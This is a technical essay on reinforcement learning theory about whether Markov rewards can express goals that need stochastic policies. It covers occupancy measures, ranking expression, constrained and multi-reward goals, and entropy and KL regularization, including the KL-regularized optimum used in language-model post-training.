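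Fixed sequences can achieve every split between two actions if and only if the discount $\gamma$ is at least one half. At each step, the current action receives a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the remaining weight. For any target split, one of the two actions must receive at least half of that remaining weight. If $\gamma\ge\tfrac12$, then $1-\gamma$ is at most one half, so the agent can take that action now without exceeding its share. Repeating this at every step makes the final split exact, because the remaining weight shrinks to zero. If $\gamma<\tfrac12$, the first step carries more than half of the total weight, so an even split is impossible.

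When the discount is exactly one half, the first step weighs as much as all later steps together, so the agent can achieve an even split by going left once and right forever after. With $k$ actions the threshold is $1-1/k$, because at every step some action still needs at least $1/k$ of the remaining weight. An even split among rock, paper and scissors therefore requires a discount of at least $\tfrac23$.

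Such sequences have long been studied in repeated games, where players may want average payoffs that no single outcome provides. Players could achieve these averages with a coin toss that everyone can see. *On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1986) and *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) showed that they can get the same averages by alternating fixed actions in the right proportions. Fudenberg and Maskin also accounted for the players' incentives, showing that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them can arise in equilibrium without a shared coin.

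So the even split requires a mixture of actions, but an agent can mix them over time instead of at random. The conclusion about Markov rewards still holds, because the fixed sequence has the same occupancy measure as the coin. Any Markov reward that makes the sequence optimal therefore also makes always left and always right optimal. A designer could make the sequence the only optimal behavior by adding the step number to the state and giving a reward of 1 for following the schedule. But the designer would have to work out the schedule first, and the reward would no longer be Markov on the original state.

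The fork is different because the agent chooses only once and has nothing to remember when it does, so memory doesn't help. Even with perfect memory, an agent that doesn't randomize goes left with probability 0 or 1.

Some problems require both memory and chance. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies goals about entire infinite runs, such as visiting a place infinitely often. In one example, the agent can stay at a marked place or leave it for good. It should make staying forever as likely as possible, but must leave in at least 90% of runs.

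An agent that leaves with some fixed positive probability at every step is certain to leave eventually, so it never succeeds. An agent that never randomizes either always stays, which violates the limit, or always leaves. The best policy tosses a weighted coin once at the start and remembers the result, staying forever with probability 0.1 and leaving otherwise. Wagner and colleagues prove that problems of this form with one constraint always have an optimal policy that randomly picks one of two memoryless policies at the start and follows it from then on. Memory cannot replace the coin toss here, because the limit applies to how often something happens across runs.

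### Using the state as a coin

A detailed enough environment can supply the randomness. Suppose every state of the fork also includes a dial whose reading, between 0 and 1, changes at random at every step. An agent that goes left whenever the reading is below 0.7 takes a fixed action in every state, yet it goes left in 70% of runs.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove a much more general result. They call an environment atomless if no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In such an environment, for any finite list of bounded reward functions and any policy, even one that randomizes and uses memory, some memoryless deterministic policy earns exactly the same expected discounted return under every reward on the list. The ordinary variation in the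 states is enough, so the environment needs no separate dial.

For a single reward, the argument gradually changes one deterministic policy into another by switching the action on a larger and larger set of states. Because no single state has any weight, the return changes continuously and takes every value between the two policies' returns. In a finite environment, switching the action in even one state can make the return jump. Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the argument to several rewards by induction on their number. This extension is the difficult part, and its one-step case includes a classical theorem of Lyapunov about the values that several measures can take together.

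By the theorem, many of the goals that seemed to require chance can be met without it. A goal with constraints on expected returns involves only a finite list of returns. The share of time spent in a region is also a return, with a reward of 1 inside the region and 0 outside. An agent in an atomless environment can therefore, without randomizing, divide its time among finitely many regions as evenly as any stochastic policy could.

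The guarantee covers only finitely many returns, so it excludes a goal that depends on the occupancy of infinitely many separate regions. It also holds for one fixed starting distribution, and a deterministic policy that matches a stochastic one from that distribution may not match it from another. The rewards must be bounded, although Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the result to some unbounded ones. No finite environment is atomless, but a fine enough one comes close. If the dial had 256 equally likely readings, the agent could go left on 179 of them, or 69.9% of the time.

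A goal that a deterministic policy can meet may still have no reward that expresses it exactly. On the fork with the dial, a designer can give a reward of 1 for going left when the dial reads below 0.7 or right when it reads above. The policy that follows the dial is then the only optimal one, except for differences at readings with total probability zero. But an agent that ignores the dial and goes left with probability 0.7 meets the 70/30 target equally well, and it collects the reward in only 58% of runs. As with the coin-toss action, the reward favors one way of meeting the goal over the others.

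### Exploring for an unknown task

A goal that requires randomizing may also be a proxy for a larger problem. Hazan and colleagues, who proposed state entropy, cite work suggesting that learning without a reward may help the agent with tasks it meets later. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) name two uses for visiting states evenly, which are to provide a starting point for later training and to find rare rewards. If that is the purpose, the designer ultimately wants success on the later task.

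We can put a small version of this problem on the fork. A prize lies on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and the agent has two runs in which to find it. If it remembers nothing between runs and goes left with probability $q$ each time, it misses a prize on the left with probability $(1-q)^2$ and one on the right with probability $q^2$. Its chance of success is

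$$1-0.7(1-q)^2-0.3q^2=0.79-(q-0.7)^2.$$

This gives the policies the same ranking as the squared distance from the 70/30 target. If the prize is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of success is $0.75-(q-0.5)^2$, which gives the same ranking as state entropy.

| Plan for two runs | Chance of success, prize equally likely on each side | Chance of success, prize on the left with probability 0.7 |
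|---|---|---|
| Left both times | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Best random policy without memory | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| One run on each side | 1 | 1 |

The larger problem has an ordinary reward of 1 for finding the prize. Randomizing is best only because the agent cannot remember the first run during the second. With memory, it would try the other side on the second run and always find the prize. Two robots searching at the same time could do equally well by agreeing beforehand who goes where. If they must run the same program and cannot communicate, they are in the same position as the organization in Isbell's interpretation.

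The right proportions also depend on the larger problem. With a single run, the agent should always go left. With three runs and no memory between them, it should go left about 60% of the time, and with more runs the best probability moves toward one half. A designer who chooses a 70/30 split because it matches the odds of where the prize is will be right only if there are two runs.

Hazan and colleagues' method shows that exploration may need little randomness. The method repeatedly estimates the occupancies of a mixture of policies, uses the gradient of the goal at those occupancies as a reward, finds a good policy for that reward and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it throughout. If the individual policies are deterministic, this draw is the only random step. Someone who controls many runs could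 replace the draw with a fixed rotation, for example by assigning one policy to seven runs out of ten and another to the other three.

This explanation does not apply to a designer who values the proportions for their own sake. Even where it does apply, the reward for finding the prize is defined on the two-run problem. There is still no Markov reward on the original fork that ranks the policies by their chance of success.

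### Scoring a single run

Mutti and colleagues score each run by the entropy of its visits, which measures how even they are, and then average the scores, rather than averaging the visits over many runs and scoring the result. Because entropy is concave, the average score of individual runs is never higher than the score of the averaged visits.

On the fork, every policy then gets the same state entropy. For the 70/30 target the change is more striking. A run that goes left has a squared distance of 0.146 from the target and a run that goes right has 0.794, so the expected distance is

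$$0.146\,q+0.794\,(1-q).$$

This is a straight line in $q$, and the best policy is to always go left. A reward of 1 in the left state and 0 elsewhere ranks all policies exactly as this version of the goal does.

Memory makes no difference to averaged visits, but it can improve individual runs. In one of Mutti and colleagues' examples, an agent starts between two rooms, with just enough time to explore each once and return to the middle. A memoryless agent does best on averaged visits by tossing a coin to choose a room every time it is in the middle. Half of its runs then explore the same room twice. (Mutti and colleagues describe left twice, right twice and one visit to each room as equally likely, but with two fair tosses the agent visits both rooms half the time.) An agent that remembers its first choice explores both rooms in every run.

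For single-run state entropy, there is always an optimal deterministic policy that uses the history. The proof treats the whole history as the state and rewards the agent at the end with the entropy of its state visits. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* applies the same construction to other single-run goals. Because the reward is Markov on histories, the usual theorem guarantees an optimal deterministic policy, although that policy may need to take different actions on different visits to the same original state.

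Mutti and colleagues also prove that if every best memoryless policy has to randomize at some point, those policies do strictly worse than the best policy with memory. They say a memoryless agent randomizes because it doesn't know its own history, much as the driver doesn't know which intersection this is. Their memoryless policies can use the time, and in an environment without randomness, a clock can replace the rest of the history. For instance, the agent between the two rooms could go left at the start and right at the halfway point.

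The amount of memory the agent needs varies. In a simulation with three states in a row and nine steps, it needs to remember only the state it has just left. When it returns to the middle from one side, it goes to the other, which makes every run as even as possible. The best policy that uses neither memory nor the time picks a side at random with equal probability when in the middle, and often produces uneven runs. In another simulation, in which the agent must move against a current to reach the farthest state, it does worse with any memory shorter than the full run.

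In general, replacing chance with memory takes a lot of computation. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run, and Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for single-run entropy is NP-hard. Deterministic policies for constrained goals are also hard to find, even in McMahan's setting, where they can use the whole history. For goals defined on averaged visits, by contrast, a designer who knows the environment can find the best stochastic policy efficiently. So chance may be a sensible substitute for memory even when memory is available.

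A designer may also pool the visits from several runs before scoring them. On the fork, two runs that go opposite ways have a pooled entropy of 0.949 nats, and two that go the same way have 0.325. If a separate coin toss decides each run's direction, the average is 0.637, while two coordinated runs can always go opposite ways and reach 0.949. With ten runs, each decided by its own toss, the average rises to about 0.90. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* gives a general bound on how much a designer loses by optimizing averaged visits when only $n$ runs will count. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the distinction between averaged visits and the visits in those $n$ runs matters most when an agent gets only a few attempts.

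A goal that limits an expected total is the same for one run as for many, because the expected total for one run equals the average over many. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the agent must still stay on the left with probability $\tfrac23$, even if it will act only once. It can meet the goal without randomizing only if the designer changes the limit, for example by applying it to the actual total of every run.

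## What "expressing a goal" means, and which goals the argument misses

Whether a stochastic optimal policy counts against Markov rewards depends first on what "express" means. Abel and Ho argue that reward numbers have no meaning until someone decides how they add up to a value and how values correspond to preferences between policies. Weak, exact and ranking expression are three such decisions, and a goal can be expressible under one but not another.

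The table assumes that the goal has only one best policy, counting policies that differ only in states they never reach as the same.

| Sense of "express" | The best policy is stochastic | The best policy is deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Always possible. A reward of 0 for the policy's actions and −1 for all others makes it optimal. | Always possible, with the same reward. |
| Exact | Never possible. Any reward that makes it optimal also makes some deterministic policy optimal. | Always possible. The same reward leaves no other policy to tie with it. |
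| Ranking | Never possible. A reward with the right ranking would make it the only optimum. | Sometimes possible. The goal must order occupancy measures as some linear function does. |

The argument from stochastic optima covers only the middle column. There are also goals with a deterministic optimum that no Markov reward can express, either because no reward reproduces their ranking or because they have several best policies and no reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

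### The full condition for exact expression

A designer can choose any nonempty set of allowed actions in each state, and the 0/−1 reward then makes a policy optimal if and only if it takes only allowed actions in the states it reaches. Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that the optimal policies of every Markov reward can be defined by allowed actions in this way. The condition therefore determines whether a Markov reward can exactly express any given goal, including one with several best policies.

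It also gives a simple test. For each state, we can list every action that at least one of the goal's best policies takes there. If some policy takes only the actions listed for each state but isn't among the best, no Markov reward expresses the goal exactly. A goal whose only best policy is stochastic always fails this test.

A Markov reward can also fail to express a goal whose best policies are all deterministic. Suppose a company sends a large fleet of identical delivery robots through the fork, one run each, and wants them all on the same side, whichever it is, so that it has to maintain only one path. The best policies are $q=0$ and $q=1$, both deterministic. Together they use both actions, so the test requires the even split to be optimal too, but it is the worst policy for this company. No Markov reward makes "everyone left or everyone right" its exact set of optimal policies.

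A threshold can cause the same failure. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the goal of making an event happen with at least a certain probability, with no credit for exceeding it. If the agent should go left in at least half of all runs, every $q$ from 0.5 to 1 is equally good. The policies with $q$ below 1 use both actions, so any reward that makes them optimal also makes always going right optimal.

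In both examples a deterministic policy is among the best, so the argument from stochastic optima doesn't apply. The designer can also easily solve the problem with a reward of 1 in the left state, which makes "always left" the only optimal policy. That policy is among the best for both goals, so the only drawback is that the reward rules out others that are just as good.

A remedy of this kind exists whenever at least one of the goal's best policies is deterministic, because the 0/−1 reward can make that policy the only optimum. Otherwise, there is none. So the argument from stochastic optima covers exactly the goals for which every Markov reward has an optimal policy that the designer would reject, though it misses many failures of exact expression.

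### Failures among deterministic policies

Abel and colleagues count only deterministic policies, and under that restriction a Markov reward can express the fleet's goal. The fork has only two deterministic policies, both are good, and a reward of zero everywhere makes both optimal.

Their two-state example, where the agent should use each of two actions, A and B, in exactly one state, has no suitable reward even so. Suppose that the agent moves to the other state at every step, whatever it does. Write AB for the policy that takes A in the first state and B in the second, and likewise for the other three. Then for every Markov reward,

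$$J(AB)+J(BA)=J(AA)+J(BB),$$

because each side contains both actions in both states, weighted by the same state occupancies. The two good policies, AB and BA, therefore have the same average return as the two bad ones, so a reward cannot place both good policies above both bad ones. Abel and colleagues find that the example has no suitable reward for any transition probabilities or any discount factor.

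Another of their examples is the task "always move the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward ranks these four above all others. By a standard result, if a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good. But any single change to "always left" gives an unacceptable policy, because it sometimes moves in another direction. The same is true of the other three, so all four would have to be optimal. Then every direction would be optimal in every position, and moving at random would be optimal too, even though it is unacceptable.

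For the designer, the right action in one position depends on what the agent does in the others. A Markov reward assigns a value to each action in each state separately, so it cannot reward consistency across positions.

Abel and colleagues use two criteria for whether a reward expresses a goal. Under the stricter one, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest return. Under the looser one, they only need to earn more than every unacceptable policy. Some goals can be expressed only under the looser criterion. If the designer in the two-state example accepts AA, AB and BA but not BB, no reward meets the stricter criterion, because by the equation above, BB would tie with the other three whenever they tie with each other. But a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B meets the looser one. With a discount of 0.9, AA earns 1, AB 0.526, BA 0.474 and BB 0 (scaled by $1-\gamma$, as before).

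They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes the occupancies of the acceptable policies and of their neighbors, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A linear program then searches for a reward under which every acceptable policy beats every neighbor. The same fact about single changes shows that checking the neighbors is enough. From any unacceptable policy, a series of single changes, none of which lowers the return, leads to an optimal policy, and since that policy is acceptable, the series must pass through a neighbor.

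Abel and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate how common the failures are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many had a suitable reward. The environments had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities, except when the experiment varied one of these features. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Clearly more sets had one under the looser criterion than under the stricter one, and the share that did fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to their environments.

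The experiment shows that failures also occur outside contrived examples, but a random set of policies doesn't much resemble a person's goal. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If every policy reaches every state, a set of two policies has a suitable reward only when the two differ in exactly one state. Only 8 of the 80 other policies differ from a given policy in this way, so most random pairs fail. People's goals usually have more structure, such as a place to reach or an action to avoid, and a reward can easily express many of them.

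### Separating good policies from bad ones

Miura extends the looser criterion to stochastic policies. The designer lists a finite number of good and bad policies and asks for a reward under which every good policy's return reaches some threshold and every bad policy's return falls below it. Such a reward exists if and only if no weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures equals a weighted average of the bad policies' occupancy measures.

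The condition is necessary because return is linear. An average of policies that reach the threshold also reaches it, and an average of policies that fall short also falls short, so the two averages cannot be equal. The condition is sufficient because a hyperplane can separate any two non-overlapping convex bodies with finitely many corners, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives the reward.

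On the fork, the goal of going left in at least half of all runs meets the condition, because the good policies lie at one end of the line and the bad ones at the other. A reward of 1 in the left state with a threshold of 0.45 separates them, although no reward expresses the goal exactly. The fleet's goal fails the condition because the even split, a bad policy, is an average of the two good ones. Requiring minimum returns from several rewards at once doesn't capture the fleet's goal either, since any average of policies that meet all the minimums also meets them.

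Several rewards are enough when all the listed policies are deterministic, provided that no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. Each bad policy's occupancy measure is then a corner of the set of possible measures that no average of the good ones can equal, so one reward can exclude it. For the two-state task, Miura needs only two rewards. The first gives 1 for each use of B, and the second gives −1. Minimums of 0.2 and −0.8 require the agent to take B between 20% and 80% of the time. AB and BA satisfy this, at 47.4% and 52.6%, while AA and BB don't.

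### Which rankings a reward can reproduce

Ranking expression is the most demanding sense, and even some goals with one deterministic optimum fail it. Skalse and Abate prove that if a goal combines the expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$ of several Markov rewards, and a single Markov reward reproduces the goal's ranking, then some weighted sum $w_1r_1+\dots+w_kr_k$ of the original rewards also reproduces it.

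In the proof, two policies with the same $J_1,\dots,J_k$ must tie because the goal depends only on these returns. Any change in occupancy that preserves them must therefore also preserve the single reward's return. All the returns are linear in occupancy, and a linear function that changes only when at least one of $k$ others does is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to Harsanyi's result about social welfare. Their theorem needs only the distributions that policies in the given environment can produce, whereas Harsanyi's considers every possible lottery over outcomes.

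The theorem rules out many natural ways to combine rewards. One is to maximize whichever return is lowest. If one reward is 1 in the left state of the fork and the other is 1 in the right state, the even split is the best policy for this goal, so the argument from stochastic optima covers it. Another, which that argument doesn't cover, is to give the rewards strict priorities, so that the second matters only between policies that tie on the first.

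Suppose the fork has a third, dangerous branch in the middle, and let $L$, $M$ and $R$ be the probabilities of going left, middle and right. The designer prefers policies with a lower $M$ and, among policies with the same $M$, those with a higher $L$. The only optimal policy is then to always go left. A reward of 1 for left, $-K$ for middle and 0 for right has the same unique optimum for any positive $K$. But even with $K=100$, a policy with $M=0.005$ and $L=0.995$ earns more reward than always going right, although the designer ranks it lower because it sometimes enters the dangerous branch. A larger $K$ still leaves such mismatches, but at smaller values of $M$.

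Goals with strict priorities always have a deterministic optimum. The policies that are best on the first reward form a face of the occupancy polytope, and those among them that are best on the second form a smaller face, so in a finite environment some single reward expresses the goal exactly. But no single reward reproduces the goal's ranking of policies unless one of the two rewards makes the other redundant. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterizes the vectors of rewards that such preferences require. It also shows that the optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with an ordinary reward, whereas optimal policies for constrained problems do not. Single rewards therefore fail to reproduce the rankings of strict-priority and constrained goals for different reasons, and only constrained goals can require a stochastic policy.

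A smooth goal can fail in the same way. With three harmless branches, suppose the score is

$$2L-(M-R)^2.$$

The first term is at most 2 and the second is never positive, so the score is highest only when $L=1$. A reward of 1 in the left state and 0 elsewhere expresses this goal exactly. But always middle and always right both score −1, so a reward that reproduced the ranking would have to give them equal returns. By linearity, an even mixture of the two would then earn the same return, but its score is 0, so no reward reproduces the ranking.

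| Left / middle / right | Score (higher is better) | Return with reward 1 on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 2 | 0.90 |
| 90% / 10% / 0% | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| 40% / 60% / 0% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 30% / 35% / 35% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0% / 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | −1 | 0 |

The reward ranks the third and fourth policies in the wrong order and gives the last two the same value. The example needs a third branch because, on the original fork, a concave score that is highest only at $q=1$ strictly increases with $q$, so a reward of 1 on the left gives the same ranking.

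### Nonlinear scores that cause no trouble

Under Skalse and Abate's theorem, a Markov reward can express any strictly increasing function of the weighted sum. This includes nonlinear functions such as the logarithm of a positive return and the earlier example, $-e^{-J}$. Suppose a reward of 1 in the start and left states gives the fork a return of $J(q)=0.1+0.9q$, and the goal is to maximize its logarithm. The scores at $q=0$, $0.5$ and $1$ are −2.30, −0.60 and 0. The middle score is above the average of the other two, so the goal is concave in occupancy, but the original reward still ranks every policy correctly.

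Whether a reward can express the goal exactly depends on where the designer applies the logarithm. If the designer adds the logarithms of two returns, one from each branch, the total is highest at the even split and no reward expresses it exactly. If the designer instead takes the logarithm of each run's return and then averages, the score on the fork is $-2.30\,(1-q)$. This is linear in $q$, and a reward of about −2.56 in the right state and 0 elsewhere reproduces it.

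That last reward works only because the fork has two possible runs. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount is at least one half, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions the same way can have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no Markov reward's return can equal the logarithm of another's on every sequence, unless the returns never vary. They acknowledge that exceptions can arise in a particular environment, where many sequences are impossible, but they consider these unimportant because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would not carry over to another one.

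They make the same point about goals that concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can return and reward it for staying in them. But this list depends on the environment's transitions, so no single reward works in all environments. If a reward must carry over from one environment to another, more goals therefore become impossible to express, for a reason unrelated to chance.

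### When the learner stops short of the optimum

Skalse and Abate judge rewards mainly by how they rank policies. Learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to compare suboptimal ones correctly. Subramani and colleagues give the same reason for using rankings to compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. Abel and colleagues illustrate the concern with a grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is defined only by its best policy, nothing distinguishes walking into the fire from standing still.

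A reward that expresses a goal exactly can still be dangerous. Suppose the left branch is best, the middle is harmless and the right is a disaster. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9 make always going left the only optimal policy, so they express "go left" exactly. But a learner that never discovers the left branch will choose the disastrous right branch, because its reward is higher than the middle's.

But most designers don't need a reward that reproduces the whole ranking. With the score $2L-(M-R)^2$ and a reward of 1 for going left, a learner that goes left with probability $1-\varepsilon$ falls at most $2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ short of the best score. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is about 0.10, on a scale that runs from −1 to 2. The reward's ranking is seriously wrong only among policies far from optimal.

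Something similar holds whenever a reward expresses a goal exactly. Because the occupancy polytope has flat faces, a policy's distance from the optimal set is at most proportional to its shortfall in return. If the goal's score changes continuously with occupancy, a learner that comes close to the highest return also comes close to the highest score. The smaller the margin between the best actions and the rest, the closer the return needs to be. In the disaster example, the margin is only 0.1, and changing the reward on the right from 0.9 to −10 widens it enough to remove the danger. In the strict-priorities example, the larger $K$ is, the less a nearly optimal policy can use the dangerous branch.

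Weak expression offers no such protection. For state entropy on the fork, a learner can earn the highest possible return and still lose 0.624 nats by always going left. Better training cannot fix this, because the return is already at its maximum. A stochastic optimum is therefore a more serious problem than an imperfect ranking for a learner that gets close to the optimum, though the ranking of poor policies may matter just as much for one that stops far away.

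A reward can rank every policy correctly and still be hard to learn from. Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up training, and some additions leave every comparison between policies unchanged. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner who sets the intermediate goal of beating yesterday's time. To preserve the original goal, the runner must also penalize slowing down. Otherwise, the runner could gain reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. With the right penalty, the extra rewards shift every policy's return by the same amount. The original and modified rewards then express the same goals in all three senses, but a learner may find a good policy much sooner with one than with the other.

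## Training methods that add an entropy or KL term to the reward

The argument from stochastic optima assumes that the learner maximizes only expected reward. Many training methods add a term to the reward that depends on the policy's probabilities. With such a term, a Markov reward can make a stochastic policy the only optimum.

### The entropy bonus and the KL penalty

An entropy bonus gives the agent extra credit for choosing unpredictably. In each state it visits, the agent receives the entropy of its action probabilities there, multiplied by a weight $\alpha>0$:

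$$J_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

A KL penalty instead charges the agent for departing from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each state the agent loses $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)},$$

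which is zero when the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. The two terms are closely related. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, minus the divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the expected value of $\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is therefore an entropy bonus of the same weight plus an ordinary Markov reward of $\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$.

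Designers often add these terms to help training. According to Belomestny and colleagues, an entropy bonus encourages exploration and makes the learner less likely to settle on a poor deterministic policy. But the bonus also changes which policy is optimal. If both branches of the fork have equal rewards, any positive $\alpha$ makes the even split the only optimum.

With no reward, the entropy bonus ranks all policies on the fork in the same order as state entropy does, because the agent's only choice there also determines which states it visits. The two rankings differ in the environment of Viteri and colleagues, where one action leads to a random state. The bonus alone makes the agent choose each action half the time, which gives a state entropy of 0.831 nats. Always taking the action that leads to a random state gives a higher state entropy of 0.949 nats.

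### A reward for any set of probabilities

Suppose a designer wants a particular policy $\pi^*$ that gives every action in every state a positive probability. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi^*(a|s)$$

makes $\pi^*$ the only optimal policy, apart from what a policy does in states it never visits.

To prove this, add up what another policy $\pi$ can expect in a state $s$, counting both the reward and the bonus:

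$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\alpha\ln\pi^*(a|s)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)=-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big).$$

Summing over time gives

$$J_\alpha(\pi)=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

KL divergence is never negative, so no policy can score above 0, and $\pi^*$ scores exactly 0. Any policy that scores 0 must agree with $\pi^*$ in every state it visits, so it moves through the environment exactly as $\pi^*$ does and visits the same states. The same calculation works for a policy with memory, because the divergence can be taken after each possible history.

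At the fork, let $\alpha=1$ and suppose the agent should go left 70% of the time. The reward is $\ln0.7\approx-0.357$ for going left and $\ln0.3\approx-1.204$ for going right. Without the entropy bonus, the agent would always go left. With the bonus, the score (scaled by $1-\gamma$, as before) is −0.036 for always going left, −0.120 for always going right, −0.009 for an even split and 0 for the 70/30 split. The reward term is still linear in $q$, but the bonus adds the curve $0.1\,h(q)$, and the sum peaks at $q=0.7$.

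The reward and bonus together rank policies by their KL divergence from the 70/30 split, which gives a slightly different ranking from squared distance. Going left 50% of the time and going left 90% of the time are equally far from the target in squared distance, but the divergence is 0.087 at 50% and 0.116 at 90%. The reward and bonus therefore make exactly the same policy optimal as the squared-distance goal does, but don't rank all the other policies the same way.

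Other rewards work too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterize all the rewards that lead to a given policy under an entropy bonus. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes them as

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi^*(a|s)+f(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)f(s'),$$

where $f$ is any function of the state. The last two terms have the form of a trivial reward, one that makes all policies tie. A designer can therefore add any trivial reward to the log-probability reward and change nothing about the optimum.

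### What the method costs

The designer must already know the right probabilities to write down the log-probability reward, as was true of the gradient reward. The log-probability reward at least leads the learner to those probabilities, so the method is useful to someone who knows the target but cannot set the policy directly.

The reward also produces the intended policy for only one value of $\alpha$. If the designer computes it for a weight of $\alpha$ and the learner uses $\alpha'$, the odds of left to right on the fork become $(0.7/0.3)^{\alpha/\alpha'}$. Halving the weight makes the agent go left 84% of the time, and doubling it makes the agent go left 60% of the time. The even split is an exception, because equal rewards produce it at any positive weight. Bonuses other than entropy lead to different rewards for the same policy, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple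 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so the reward specifies a goal only together with the bonus.

With an entropy bonus, small errors in the reward do less harm than they do when the agent randomizes only because two actions are tied. Suppose the left and right branches should be equally good, but the designer mistakenly adds 0.01 to the reward for each step in the left state, which raises the value of going left by 0.09. If the bonus has weight $\alpha=1$, the agent goes left 52% of the time instead of 50%. But if $\alpha=0.01$, it goes left 99.99% of the time, almost the same as without the bonus, when it would always go left.

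The bonus also reverses which goals are hard to express. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that under any finite reward, the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. No reward therefore expresses "always go left" exactly, though a large enough reward for going left brings the optimal policy arbitrarily close to it. The goal that a fleet go all left or all right can't be expressed either, because the optimal policy is now unique and no reward can make both policies optimal. Unlike the entropy bonus, a KL penalty can rule out an action entirely. If the reference policy never takes an action, taking it would make the penalty infinite, so the optimal policy never takes it.

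Whether adding an entropy or KL term refutes the original argument depends on what counts as the reward. The term depends on how likely the agent was to choose an action, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that probability. The proof is therefore compatible with the claim that Markov rewards are insufficient on their own, but it contradicts the claim that no learner trained on a Markov reward can have a stochastic policy as its only optimum.

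### The optimum for a language model

The distinction matters for language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with a reward and a KL penalty. The reward may come from an automatic check of the answer or from a second model that predicts human preferences. The penalty usually measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from what it was before this stage.

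A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but we can treat the prompt as the state and a complete answer $y$ as a single action. Training then aims to maximize

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward,

$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

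where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{G(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G).$$

The first term is a constant, so the only optimum is $\pi=G$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity and uses it to find a reward that produces a chosen distribution $\pi^*$. The designer can set the reward to $\beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which is positive for answers the reference gives less often than $\pi^*$ does and negative for those it gives more often. This is the log-probability reward with a correction for the reference.

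Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. The table shows the optimal percentages of A and B for three pairs of rewards.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Optimum at $\beta=0.1$ | Optimum at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59.5 / 40.5 | 0.02 / 99.98 |
| 1 | 1.139 | 50 / 50 | 0.0004 / 99.9996 |

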